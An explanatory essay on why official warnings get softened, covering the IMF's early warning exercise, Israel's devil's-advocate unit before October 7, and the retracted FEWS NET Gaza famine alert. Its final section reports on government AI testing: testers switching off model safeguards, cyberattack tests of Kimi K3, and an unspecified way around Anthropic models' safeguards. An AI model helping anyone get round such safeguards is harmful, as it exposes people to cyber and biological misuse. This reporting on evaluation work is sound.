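Before 2008, internal review made the IMF's global reports milder. The IMF's presentation to ministers avoids most of that process. Management appoints a senior staff member to lead a team from several departments. The team gathers ideas from investors, academics and colleagues. The First Deputy Managing Director, the IMF's second-in-command, helps choose the topics and gives the presentation. Management and department heads see a draft, but it does not go through the usual departmental review.

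The FSB's presentation depends more on agreement. A group drawn from its members does the analysis. By the time of the 2018 evaluation, according to Zettelmeyer, the text went to a committee of members on a "no-objection basis", meaning it went ahead unless somebody objected. This gave members a chance to challenge a passage about their own banks.

The IMF's team described how several unlikely events might combine, while the FSB concentrated on more likely problems and on unfinished financial regulation. Zettelmeyer found the IMF's presentations imaginative and the FSB's closer to what a published report would contain. One would expect this difference if consensus drafting makes warnings more cautious. But the two bodies had also divided the work, with the FSB taking nearer-term questions of supervision, so the approval process may explain only part of the difference.

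Both evaluations criticized the presentations for not being integrated, since a new banking rule, for example, might worsen a danger that the IMF was studying. Zettelmeyer thought a joint team might help if the IMF's staff kept their independence.

### Risks that ministers heard about first

Zettelmeyer reviewed the outlines of the presentations from 2013 to 2017 and found several risks that the IMF's team had raised or examined before the authors of the published reports did:

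| Date | What the IMF's team told ministers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rich economies could stagnate for a long time | The subject later became a focus of the *World Economic Outlook* |
| April 2013 | A badly managed end to easy money in the US could hurt emerging economies | Markets fell sharply the next month |
| October 2013 | A slowdown in China could have wider consequences | The *Outlook* took up the subject six months later |
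| October 2014 | A crisis could begin among firms that manage other people's investments | The *Global Financial Stability Report* analysed this in similar depth in 2015 |
| April 2015 | A growing US trade deficit could lead to protectionism | The United States imposed broad new tariffs from 2018 |

This is a good record, but the list contains only successes. A full assessment would also count the dangers the team described that never appeared, and those it left out. Being early is also easier for a team that chooses one or two striking subjects than for one whose report must cover the whole world economy.

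The warning of April 2013 can be compared more closely because Robinson set out what the IMF told different audiences that month. The US Federal Reserve had been buying bonds to hold down long-term interest rates, and investors looking for better returns had moved money into emerging economies. IMF staff disagreed about what would happen when the Fed stopped. Some relied on models in which the Fed would tighten only because the US economy was strong, and that strength would help other countries' exports. Others feared that investors would panic.

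The staff wrote in the *Outlook* that any increase in the extra interest emerging economies paid would probably be limited and temporary. In the confidential meeting, ministers were advised to prepare for volatility and given specific measures to reduce the risk. On 22 May the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, discussed the subject in Congress. Interest rates in emerging economies then rose significantly more than standard models had predicted.

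Honest disagreement explains much of the gap between the private and public messages, since the *Outlook* had models to support its view and was not mainly about tail risks. But the public heard a confident forecast without learning that other IMF economists doubted it. Publishing both views would have been unlikely to start a run on any particular bank. It might also have done little good, because only about a month remained before Bernanke spoke.

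### The most extreme risks

The IMF's team generally left out the most extreme risks because it thought they were unlikely to lead to a useful discussion. Yet if missing a catastrophe does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, a warning is justified once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.5%.

In spring 2013 the IMF formally set up a group of economists below the rank of division chief to look for risks that their colleagues had missed. The group sent its reports to IMF management. In February 2013, before its formal creation, it had flagged the end of the Fed's bond purchases, but as one of 19 possible shocks. Robinson suggested that the Executive Board should sometimes discuss the group's more extreme risks informally, which would keep them under consideration without taking time from the ministers' short meeting.

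From October 2016, the Early Warning Exercise team focused increasingly on politics, technology and declining trust. Zettelmeyer thought this shift might well be appropriate but worried that ministers would have fewer chances to discuss financial dangers in private. As one remedy, he proposed a separate confidential meeting for their deputies.

### What ministers did with the warnings

Very few of the officials Robinson interviewed could name a policy the exercise had influenced. One central bank governor had asked staff to study what a risk meant for their country, and a finance minister had used an idea from the meeting in a speech. IMF staff believed some ministers' views had changed noticeably, but the staff treated each presentation as a separate event and made little attempt to follow up.

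Ministers often did not tell their own officials what they had heard. Those who represented several countries did not always brief the other countries, partly because the meeting fell at a very busy time. In one major country, senior officials did not know that the Executive Board received a briefing beforehand. Officials who knew so little about the exercise could hardly trace its effects, so it may have influenced more policies than they could name.

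In 2018 Zettelmeyer again found that policymakers who missed the meeting rarely learned what had happened in it. The IMF now says that it follows up the findings through its regular surveillance of countries and regions. That would address one of Robinson's criticisms, though it is the IMF's own description, not an independent finding. Follow-up matters because, as the bank example shows, secrecy loses much of its advantage if a private warning seldom leads to action.

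### What the IMF published

The *Global Financial Stability Report* reached many more people. Zettelmeyer identified six near-crises between 2013 and 2017, events that shook markets and could have done wider damage. The report had properly flagged only one beforehand, the fall in rich countries' share prices in early 2016. It had repeatedly warned that prices were too high and that a small loss of confidence could bring them down.

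They had not analysed the other five in any depth as threats to financial stability. These were the market fall of May 2013, the collapse in commodity prices, Greece's near-exit from the euro in July 2015, the turmoil in China's stock and currency markets that year, and Britain's vote to leave the European Union in 2016. They mentioned a possible British exit just before the referendum, but examined what it would mean for financial stability only afterwards.

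Fear of causing a panic might explain their silence about Greece. If Greeks had expected to leave the euro, they would have had good reason to withdraw their savings before the government converted them into a weaker currency. But this explanation doesn't fit the cases of commodity prices and the British referendum well. The authors also discussed a Greek exit openly soon after the near miss, when depositors could still have panicked.

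They more likely underestimated most of these dangers. The confidential exercise supports this view. The people who prepared it were free of the constraints of publication, yet Zettelmeyer clearly credits them with anticipating only one of the six events, the market fall of 2013. Their October 2013 warning about China concerned slower growth, not a stock market crash.

Some governments thought the published report was too alarming. Officials in China and parts of the euro area complained that it lacked nuance, and one European official told the evaluators, "It cries wolf when there are no wolves and misses the bear." Zettelmeyer considered the charge of false alarms unfair because the report described possible dangers and did not claim that they had arrived. The official's other criticism, that the report missed real dangers, was more accurate.

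### Did staff feel free to disagree?

In 2013, two years after evaluators had described groupthink and fear of dissent at the IMF, a survey asked staff about its culture. Robinson reports the percentage of favourable answers by grade:

| Statement | Grades A11–A13 | Grades A14–A15 | Grades B1–B3 | Grades B4–B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel encouraged to come up with new and better ways of doing things | 56 | 52 | 69 | 83 |
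| Employees can challenge the traditional ways of doing things | 19 | 18 | 32 | 58 |
| It is better to take a calculated risk and fail than to take no risk | 21 | 15 | 25 | 34 |

Robinson notes that most new ideas and analysis must come from the A grades, who rank below division chief. Fewer than one in five of them answered favourably about challenging traditional ways, compared with more than half of the most senior group. Managers may therefore have overestimated how free the A-grade staff felt.

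More than half of the junior staff nevertheless felt encouraged to find better ways of doing things. One explanation offered to Robinson was that the IMF welcomed new work as long as it tended to support existing positions. Another was that supervisors might censor their own teams' work to avoid trouble when other departments reviewed it.

The survey is indirect evidence about warnings, because a staff member who cannot change, for example, the travel policy might also say that the IMF resists challenge. Senior staff told Robinson that the results did not match their experience and that junior colleagues spoke up freely in an important committee. But junior staff's answers were less favourable than those from comparable organizations.

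Evidence from the IMF's internal ratings is more reassuring. Staff use models to rate how vulnerable each country is, but the team responsible for the country sets the final rating. In summer 2013 the teams kept the model-based rating for two-thirds of 145 countries. Where they changed it, they raised the vulnerability as often as they lowered it. If they had all been protecting the governments they dealt with, one would expect them to have lowered it more often than they raised it. The teams could still have been lenient towards large countries and severe towards small ones, with the changes balancing out overall.

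Robinson also examined 32 country reports from the last quarter of 2013. All of them contained a table of risks, but the staff discussed only about two-thirds of the most important risks in their concluding appraisals. Readers could find the rest in the table. The share discussed was higher for G20 members (83%) than for low-income countries (54%), so this evidence does not suggest that staff left more risks out of the appraisals for powerful countries, though the sample included only seven G20 members.

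### The 2026 review of the United States

The IMF normally starts its annual US review around May. In 2025 it waited until the end of the year because President Donald Trump's new tariffs had made the economic outlook volatile. Staff issue a short concluding statement before they finish their full report.

In OMFIF's *Is the IMF being too soft on its biggest shareholder?*, published in March 2026, Charles Collyns, who used to run the IMF's evaluation office and has worked at the US Treasury, called the IMF's concluding statement "even more low-key than usual". He acknowledged that IMF staff had contradicted the administration by writing that higher tariffs and tighter immigration controls would reduce the economy's potential growth, that rising public debt was a risk to stability, and that the central bank should stay independent.

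He thought the staff should have expressed more alarm about the harm tariffs would do to other countries and about the chance that heavy US borrowing would disturb financial markets. He conceded that a franker statement would have had little influence on the US government, but argued that other members would take the IMF's advice less seriously if it seemed to avoid criticizing the United States, its largest shareholder.

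Martin Mühleisen, another former IMF official, had the full report by May and found it candid (*The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, 2026). Staff projected that US government debt would reach 140% of annual output by 2031 and called the country's finances "a growing global stability risk". They were also direct with China, estimating that its currency might be undervalued by 12% to 21% and criticizing "unwarranted industrial policy".

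Mühleisen was troubled that these findings did not appear in the *World Economic Outlook*, the ministerial committee's communiqué or the managing director's speech before the spring meetings. He accepted that those texts concern the world economy as a whole. That is a weak defence for omitting US debt, since the staff had themselves described it as a global risk.

The two critics looked at different documents, so they can both be right. Mühleisen offers better evidence of softening because he compares the staff's findings with what the IMF told a wider audience. Collyns compares the concluding statement with what he would have written, and the staff may have been less worried than he was. Neither comparison shows that the US government asked for milder language.

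### The surveillance review

Mühleisen hoped the IMF would address the problem in its 2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review, which examined how it monitors its members. He wanted the global reports to refer to the main findings about large economies. He also proposed regular surveys asking staff whether their messages reached the Board and the public without being substantially weakened. These would test for softening more directly than the 2013 survey did, though staff would have to trust that their answers were anonymous.

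In *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro*, an open letter to the IMF's new chief economist, McIntire (2026) wrote that the Executive Board had concluded the review on 17 September. He thought that this and other recent reviews gave the IMF the analysis it needed to become more effective, but he was less hopeful about the Board, whose incentives, in his view, "do not promote honesty or independence". Mühleisen had suggested a practical test: whether the IMF's reports and speeches at its October meetings in Bangkok would refer openly to what staff had found in particular countries.

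### An open warning about AI investment

During the week of those meetings, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, publicly warned about the boom in artificial intelligence. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) wrote that investment in AI would probably exceed the amounts spent building the railways, the electricity grid and the internet. The largest cloud computing companies had increased their share of new investment-grade bonds from less than 1% to 10% in two years. They were also investing in AI developers, which then bought computing capacity from them.

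Georgieva said that share prices could fall if AI developers earned much less than investors expected. In a severe case, the fall could spread through companies that had borrowed heavily and depended on one another for business. Because investors in many countries own AI assets, she said, "the losses could spread around the world". She also warned that a major cyberattack on payments or on access to deposits could undermine confidence in the financial system.

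She could say this publicly with less risk of starting a run because she did not name a bank or company that investors might abandon. She also did not predict a crash, and she thought AI might add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. But she gave no probability for the severe case, so readers cannot tell how worried the IMF's staff are or whether she played down their concerns.

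The warning meets only part of Mühleisen's test, because it concerns an industry rather than the policies of a powerful government. It is still much more specific than the IMF's main message before 2008, when IMF staff were reassured because American lenders had passed many of their risky mortgages on to other investors. Georgieva, by contrast, treated the wide ownership of AI assets as a way for losses to spread.

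## Which safeguards keep warnings candid

Each of the main safeguards addresses a particular cause of weak warnings. Assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view may help analysts who have stopped questioning it, but it can't stop a minister from suppressing the analysts' reports.

### Appointed critics

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared people who sincerely disagree with a group and people who were told to disagree. Spirituality & Health (2018) describes one experiment in which each participant believed they were exchanging arguments about a compensation claim with three other people. The experimenters had written the others' arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that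 the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, whereas those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered other views. Perhaps this was because participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by telling some groups the advocate's own opinion, which matched the assigned position in some cases and contradicted it in others. Groups with a sincere dissenter still produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that people can't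 really argue with somebody who is pretending.

Another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, had a similar result. Groups whose members really disagreed were less one-sided in their search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate.

The sincere dissenters in Nemeth's experiments risked nothing by speaking, but in an agency where dissent can end a career, staff may stay silent unless someone is appointed as a critic, which gives at least one person permission to object.

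Requiring a review unit to object to every assessment may make its objections less informative. Suppose 5% of analysts' assessments are wrong, and the unit objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5% to 17%. If the unit has to object every time, the chance stays at 5%, and readers must judge the arguments for themselves.

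Managers may not want an effective critic. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, William Colby, the US director of central intelligence, asked for an automatic challenge to the agencies' consensus. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, reports that Colby's staff interviewed senior managers, most of whom opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some said that role-players drift towards extreme positions. George Carver, who had accepted the military's terms in the 1967 dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam, thought a devil's advocate's paper would confuse policymakers. The staff noted that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real effect, and Colby never got the automatic challenge he had asked for.

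A few of those managers saw a use for a separate worst-case paper when the less likely outcome would do serious harm, which is consistent with the reasoning behind the warning threshold.

### Israel's review unit

Israel created such a unit in its military intelligence branch after 1973, and it was right at least once when the specialists were wrong. In 2006 a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli warship. The crew had not switched on the ship's missile defences because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, the unit had pointed to reports that the group had them.

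INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book about the unit, reports that the unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person who ran it. The unit therefore depended on the official whose judgements it was supposed to test. Its constant criticism also strained relations with the analysts and could leave it without a say in their discussions.

By 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell (*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, 2024). Most Israeli officials believed that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet. Between 21 and 27 September the head of the unit argued four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.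 He sent two notes to senior military and political decision-makers and spoke at two meetings, one attended by the head of military intelligence. On 7 October Hamas fighters broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, reported in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He had an interest in showing he had been right, but an inquiry could check his notes because many people received them. The warning was also less specific than it looks in hindsight. Israel and Hamas had exchanged fire every few years, so a reader could have taken "confrontation" to mean more rockets.

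Sincere dissenters with more specific evidence did no better. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass assault. A signals intelligence sergeant wrote to senior officers that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was time to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary". Soldiers watching the border reported people examining the fence with maps, and a commander threatened one of the soldiers with a court-martial if she kept talking about it.

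An expert panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded that the available intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", JNS reported. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger review unit would have persuaded Israel's leaders.

Officers at the lower levels did suppress unwelcome reports, but higher up, sincere error is a better explanation than softening. Zitun reports in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that the military's own investigators described an "illusion of certainty" and a preference for harmony over debate. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence had seen the danger in 1973, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Israel had created the unit to counter this kind of groupthink, so its failure is strong evidence against relying on an appointed critic alone. It doesn't show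 that the unit was useless, because nobody has counted the assessments that analysts improved after its criticism.

### Fixed triggers

Officials have less room to delay an unwelcome warning if they have agreed in advance on the measurements that require one. The best-known example is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale of hunger run jointly by UN agencies, aid organizations and other bodies. An area reaches the fifth phase, famine, when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or from hunger combined with disease. The lower phases allow milder alarms, unlike WHO's all-or-nothing declaration of a health emergency.

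These criteria describe a famine that has already begun. In Somalia in 2011, about half of the deaths came before the declaration. If forecasters waited for all three measurements, their warning would come too late, so they have to judge whether an area will soon meet the criteria. That judgement brings back some of the discretion that the numbers were meant to remove.

### The alert on northern Gaza

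The US Agency for International Development (USAID) created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, in the 1980s to forecast famine, and still funded it in 2024. That autumn an Israeli military operation cut off most food to the North Gaza governorate. In November FEWS NET (2024) warned that famine would become the most likely outcome unless supplies increased dramatically. On 23 December it issued a stronger alert, forecasting that unless Israel changed its policy, two to 15 people a day would be dying of hunger and related illness at some point between January and March.

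The next day Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the alert irresponsible and said that it relied on outdated population figures. Israel Hayom (2024) gives the competing estimates. The right-hand column shows how many daily deaths would meet the famine criterion for each:

| Source of estimate | People in North Gaza | Deaths a day needed |
|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET's alert | 65,000–75,000 | 13–15 |
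| Ambassador Lew | 7,000–15,000 | 1.4–3 |
| Israeli military coordination agency | 5,000–9,000 | 1–1.8 |
| UN agency for Palestinian refugees | 10,000–15,000 | 2–3 |

FEWS NET took the alert down within hours. USAID told Jewish Insider (2024) that the reason was inaccurate population data. According to Al Jazeera's *Retraction Of Us Backed Gaza Famine Report Draws Anger Scrutiny* (2024), the network posted a notice on its website promising a new version in January.

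USAID's account supports the view that this was a correction. According to *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, 2024), the agency said it had raised the discrepancies before publication and before Lew spoke, and had asked for the retraction because the network published without resolving them. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, saw political interference and dismissed the dispute over numbers as "quibbling".

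The population estimates did matter, however. Aid groups said that only about a dozen trucks of food and water had reached the area since roughly October. If each truck carried 20 tonnes of food, and people shared it equally over 80 days and had nothing else, 75,000 people would have had 40 grams a day each, 10,000 people 300 grams, and 5,000 people 600 grams. Emergency rations are usually a little over 500 grams a day, so a forecast of famine would have been much harder to defend at the lowest estimate.

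But FEWS NET had already written in the alert that its conclusion held even if only 10,000 people remained, which is within Lew's own range. It could have published a correction that gave the lower estimates and explained how they affected the forecast, so taking down the whole alert went further than the error required.

The United States also had a motive. It was Israel's main arms supplier and had recently decided not to carry out its threat to restrict military support over the lack of aid. A famine warning would have made that decision harder to defend.

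The available evidence suggests this was probably softening. The funder disliked the message, and the network withdrew it without saying it had changed its mind about the danger. The case for softening would be stronger if USAID had accepted equally uncertain alerts about non-allied countries such as Sudan, and weaker if a draft showed that the network's own analysts had come to doubt their forecast.

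Nobody can now test the forecast, because a ceasefire began on 19 January 2025 and more food entered Gaza. FEWS NET shut down at the end of that month after President Donald Trump froze foreign aid. The freeze removed a source of evidence on hunger in many countries, but it covered aid programmes worldwide, so it was not a reprisal for the Gaza alert. The network resumed part of its work in mid-2025.

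On 22 August 2025, after Israel had again restricted supplies, the IPC announced a famine in the governorate that includes Gaza City. It thought conditions in North Gaza were at least as bad but had too little data to classify the area. A fixed trigger can therefore fail where the danger is greatest, and a government can make that more likely by keeping surveyors out.

Israel accused the IPC of lowering its standard by using a malnutrition threshold of 15% rather than 30%. The IPC had a good answer, because its published rules already set the lower threshold for surveys that measure children's upper arms instead of weighing them. Its answer was weaker on deaths, where it had inferred from incomplete records that the area met the criterion, although its rules allow this when there is clear evidence on the other two criteria.

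### Independence

Israel demanded that the IPC withdraw its finding, but the IPC did not. The IPC has many member organizations and several funders, whereas FEWS NET depended on one government. Having several funders makes it harder for any one of them to silence a warning, although they may share an interest in avoiding a subject.

A protected budget or a fixed term also makes it harder to punish the people who warn, but how much harder depends on the exceptions. The commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, about a year and a half into hers, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The single term that the COVID-19 panel proposed for WHO's Director-General would not prevent early dismissal either.

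Separate evaluation offices, such as the one that criticized the IMF's work before 2008, face a different problem, which is getting anyone to act on their findings. The IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025) covers 48 actions that management had promised in response to the evaluators' recommendations. Staff completed half of them during the year, well above the average of 35% over the previous seven reviews, but 16 of the remaining 24 were overdue. Some of the plans responded to evaluations from 2013 and 2016.

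The IMF's auditors, who compile the completion rates, say they do not assess whether the actions solved the problem. One completed action was a new measure of how long mission chiefs and their teams stay with a country. The evaluation office doubted that this measure did enough to ensure continuity, and the Executive Board broadly agreed. Management can also revise unkept promises, as it did in 2022 with eight of 24 actions that had fallen behind. Completion rates are therefore weak evidence that evaluators make an institution more candid.

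Recommendations that would take power from somebody seem to fare worse. In 1963, a commission urged Israel to strengthen civilian analysis as a counterweight to military intelligence, and the commission that investigated the 1973 war made similar proposals (Roll 2025, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*). Israel never fully carried them out, and later reviews kept returning to the subject. Roll blames inertia, resistance from military intelligence and politicians' lack of interest.

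Independence can also make leaders suspicious. According to *Israel's Oct. 7 Early Warning Failure* (Eiran, Guterman and Simantov, 2024), military intelligence reportedly warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu four times between March and July 2023 that the risk of war was growing. In July the head of the domestic security service told him that "war is coming". None of these warnings focused on Gaza. Netanyahu had called the warnings "exaggerated" in April, and Eiran and colleagues think he may have suspected his intelligence chiefs of trying to stop his plan to weaken the Supreme Court. He was like the suspicious health minister in Morris's model. A fixed term would not have helped, because the officials had already spoken openly and Netanyahu did not believe them.

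### Publication and protected dissent

Publication by default means a body must publish its assessments unless it can justify keeping them secret. This makes it harder to restrict circulation and easier to detect other kinds of softening. Because FEWS NET had published its Gaza alert, outsiders could compare the text with the ambassador's objections and see that the alert had disappeared. If USAID had persuaded the network to drop the alert before publication, outsiders might never have known it existed.

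Exceptions can weaken the rule. The IMF can delete market-sensitive passages from the reports it publishes. This is sensible if a passage could start a bank run, but outsiders cannot check whether staff used the exception for that purpose. Authors who know that a text will become public may also soften the first draft or share their real views only in conversation. Ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity* reports that the Turgeman panel delivered its conclusions about personal responsibility orally and that only a small part of its findings became public. Three years after the October 7 attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026), critics said this made lost evidence and confused testimony more likely.

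Protected channels for dissent let employees send a warning past their immediate superiors without punishment. They reduce employees' fear for their careers and make it harder for a single reluctant manager to block a warning, as an Israeli officer did in 1973 when he held back a lieutenant's papers. The US State Department has had such a channel since 1971. In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August, and to urge a faster evacuation. The message reached Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete.

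The channel delivered a blunt warning to the top within days. The department said it had taken the message into account, and it started some evacuation flights before the city fell, but nobody can say how many of those flights resulted from the diplomats' warning. Like the Israeli sergeant's email, the message shows that a channel can guarantee that officials receive a warning, but not that they believe it.

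### Scoring forecasts

Hanauer and Connell note that Israeli soldiers and analysts expressed their concern about Hamas in so many different ways that senior officers could easily dismiss individual reports. Standard terms like those Kent proposed help, but numbers help more because they let an agency compare its forecasts with what happened.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If an analyst believes a crisis has a 20% chance, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Reporting 5% gives 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or about 0.18. On average, the analyst scores best by reporting the probability they believe.

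In four years out of five, however, no crisis occurs and the analyst who reported 5% gets the better score. The benefit of honesty would exceed twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck, only after about 110 independent forecasts like this one. An agency that makes one forecast a year about the risk of a financial crisis would need more than a century. Scoring therefore works much better for frequent, short-term questions than for rare catastrophes. It also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, unless the agency weights them by the harm they do.

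Scoring forecasts can reveal a tendency to understate, if there are enough of them. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, but they were less certain than their record justified. Their underconfidence may have been ordinary caution rather than fear of delivering an unwelcome message, but either way, managers who know the size of the error can correct for it.

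### The costs of candour

All these safeguards should produce more warnings, and where the threshold for warning is low, most of the extra warnings will be false alarms. If people respond less after each false alarm, the threshold should rise. Suppose everyone heeds the first warning and each false alarm cuts the share who heed the next by a tenth. After ten false alarms, only 35% still respond. If each false alarm does as much harm as before, the threshold in the dam example rises from 4.8% to 5/(5 + 35), or 12.5%.

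There is some evidence that false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent tornado warnings had been false. It is less clear that this applies to finance ministers or generals, who receive fewer warnings and can ask for the evidence behind them. Graded alerts with stated probabilities should also damage trust less, because a warning of a 5% chance is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen.

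Punishing officials for failing to raise an alarm can make them too quick to raise one. Researchers interviewed the first class of Israeli intelligence analysts to train after October 2023 and found a fear of failure so strong that it might lead to paralysis or alarmism.

Officials can manipulate the data behind a fixed trigger. An official who wants to avoid a warning can dispute the size of the population, choose a measure that gives a lower reading, or stop collecting the data, and one who wants a warning can use similar tactics to push the figures up. A warning body can limit this by fixing its methods in advance, as the IPC did with its arm measurements, and by treating missing data as a reason for concern, as WHO did with Ebola in 2026.

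A monitor that warns candidly may also lose access to information. Suppose a bank supervisor tells an international body about 80% of the dangers it knows of, and the body warns about half of those, or 40% of the total. If a strict publication rule leads the body to warn about 90% of what it hears, but the supervisor becomes wary and reports only 40% of the dangers, the body warns about just 36% of the total. A binding duty on the supervisor to share information, even after a report it dislikes, would allow the body to publish more without learning less. In 2005, WHO's members accepted such a duty for outbreaks, but China still withheld data in January 2020.

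## Government bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities

Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's centre, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for most of 2026. Like WHO, these bodies depend on others for evidence. An AI developer decides whether they may see a model before its release, much as a government decides whether WHO may investigate an outbreak.

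### How testing works

Testers usually get access to a company's model through a voluntary agreement, sometimes before its public release. They may ask the company to switch off the model's safeguards, because if the model refuses to help, they learn little about what it could do for someone who bypassed the refusal. They need no permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Testers give each model dangerous tasks and report the results to the developer, officials or the public.

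In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In the second, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

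Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, there is about a 35% chance that all ten attempts in a test will fail, so testers could miss a dangerous ability in good faith.

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in. They put this in the detailed results, but in the summary they stressed how far the model trailed its American rivals, though they also noted that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The summary therefore gave readers more information about the model's ranking than about its abilities. It looks a little as if the testers buried the finding, but they had a reason for caution, because the simulated network had no defenders.

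Tests in biology often measure "uplift", or how much more people can do with a model than without it. The American centre has also compared safeguards, and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison (CAISI, 2026).

### Companies and political sponsors

A company that dislikes a published result can refuse to share its next model with the testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or the leading AI companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI, the American centre. Testers therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with companies, as WHO's staff had with Guinea. But OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen the centre, so at least one company it tests apparently does not want it silenced.

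The centre also depends on politicians. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress has not defined the centre's duties in law, so an administration can change them without a vote. The centre's regular budget is $10 million a year.

### The American centre in 2026

Joe Biden's administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June 2025 and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), observers expected the centre to switch from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models.

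In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the centre's director and lost the job within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Commerce Department had chosen Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

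Burns had no time to issue an unwelcome assessment, so the dismissal could not have been punishment for one. But if the Post is right, the White House judged the head of a technical body by a past employer. A later director could reasonably conclude that it was dangerous to appear to side with the wrong company.

In May the centre expanded its testing agreements with companies. The Commerce Department then removed a section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

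In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump invited companies to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. He also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

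A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, and linked it to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to continue testing internally.

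On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a secret security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow way around the models' safeguards, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

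The centre appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic disabled it, but Transformer reports that the centre's work had little influence on the decision. Secrecy can hide exaggerated warnings as easily as softened ones. In this case the government published no assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted or had good evidence.

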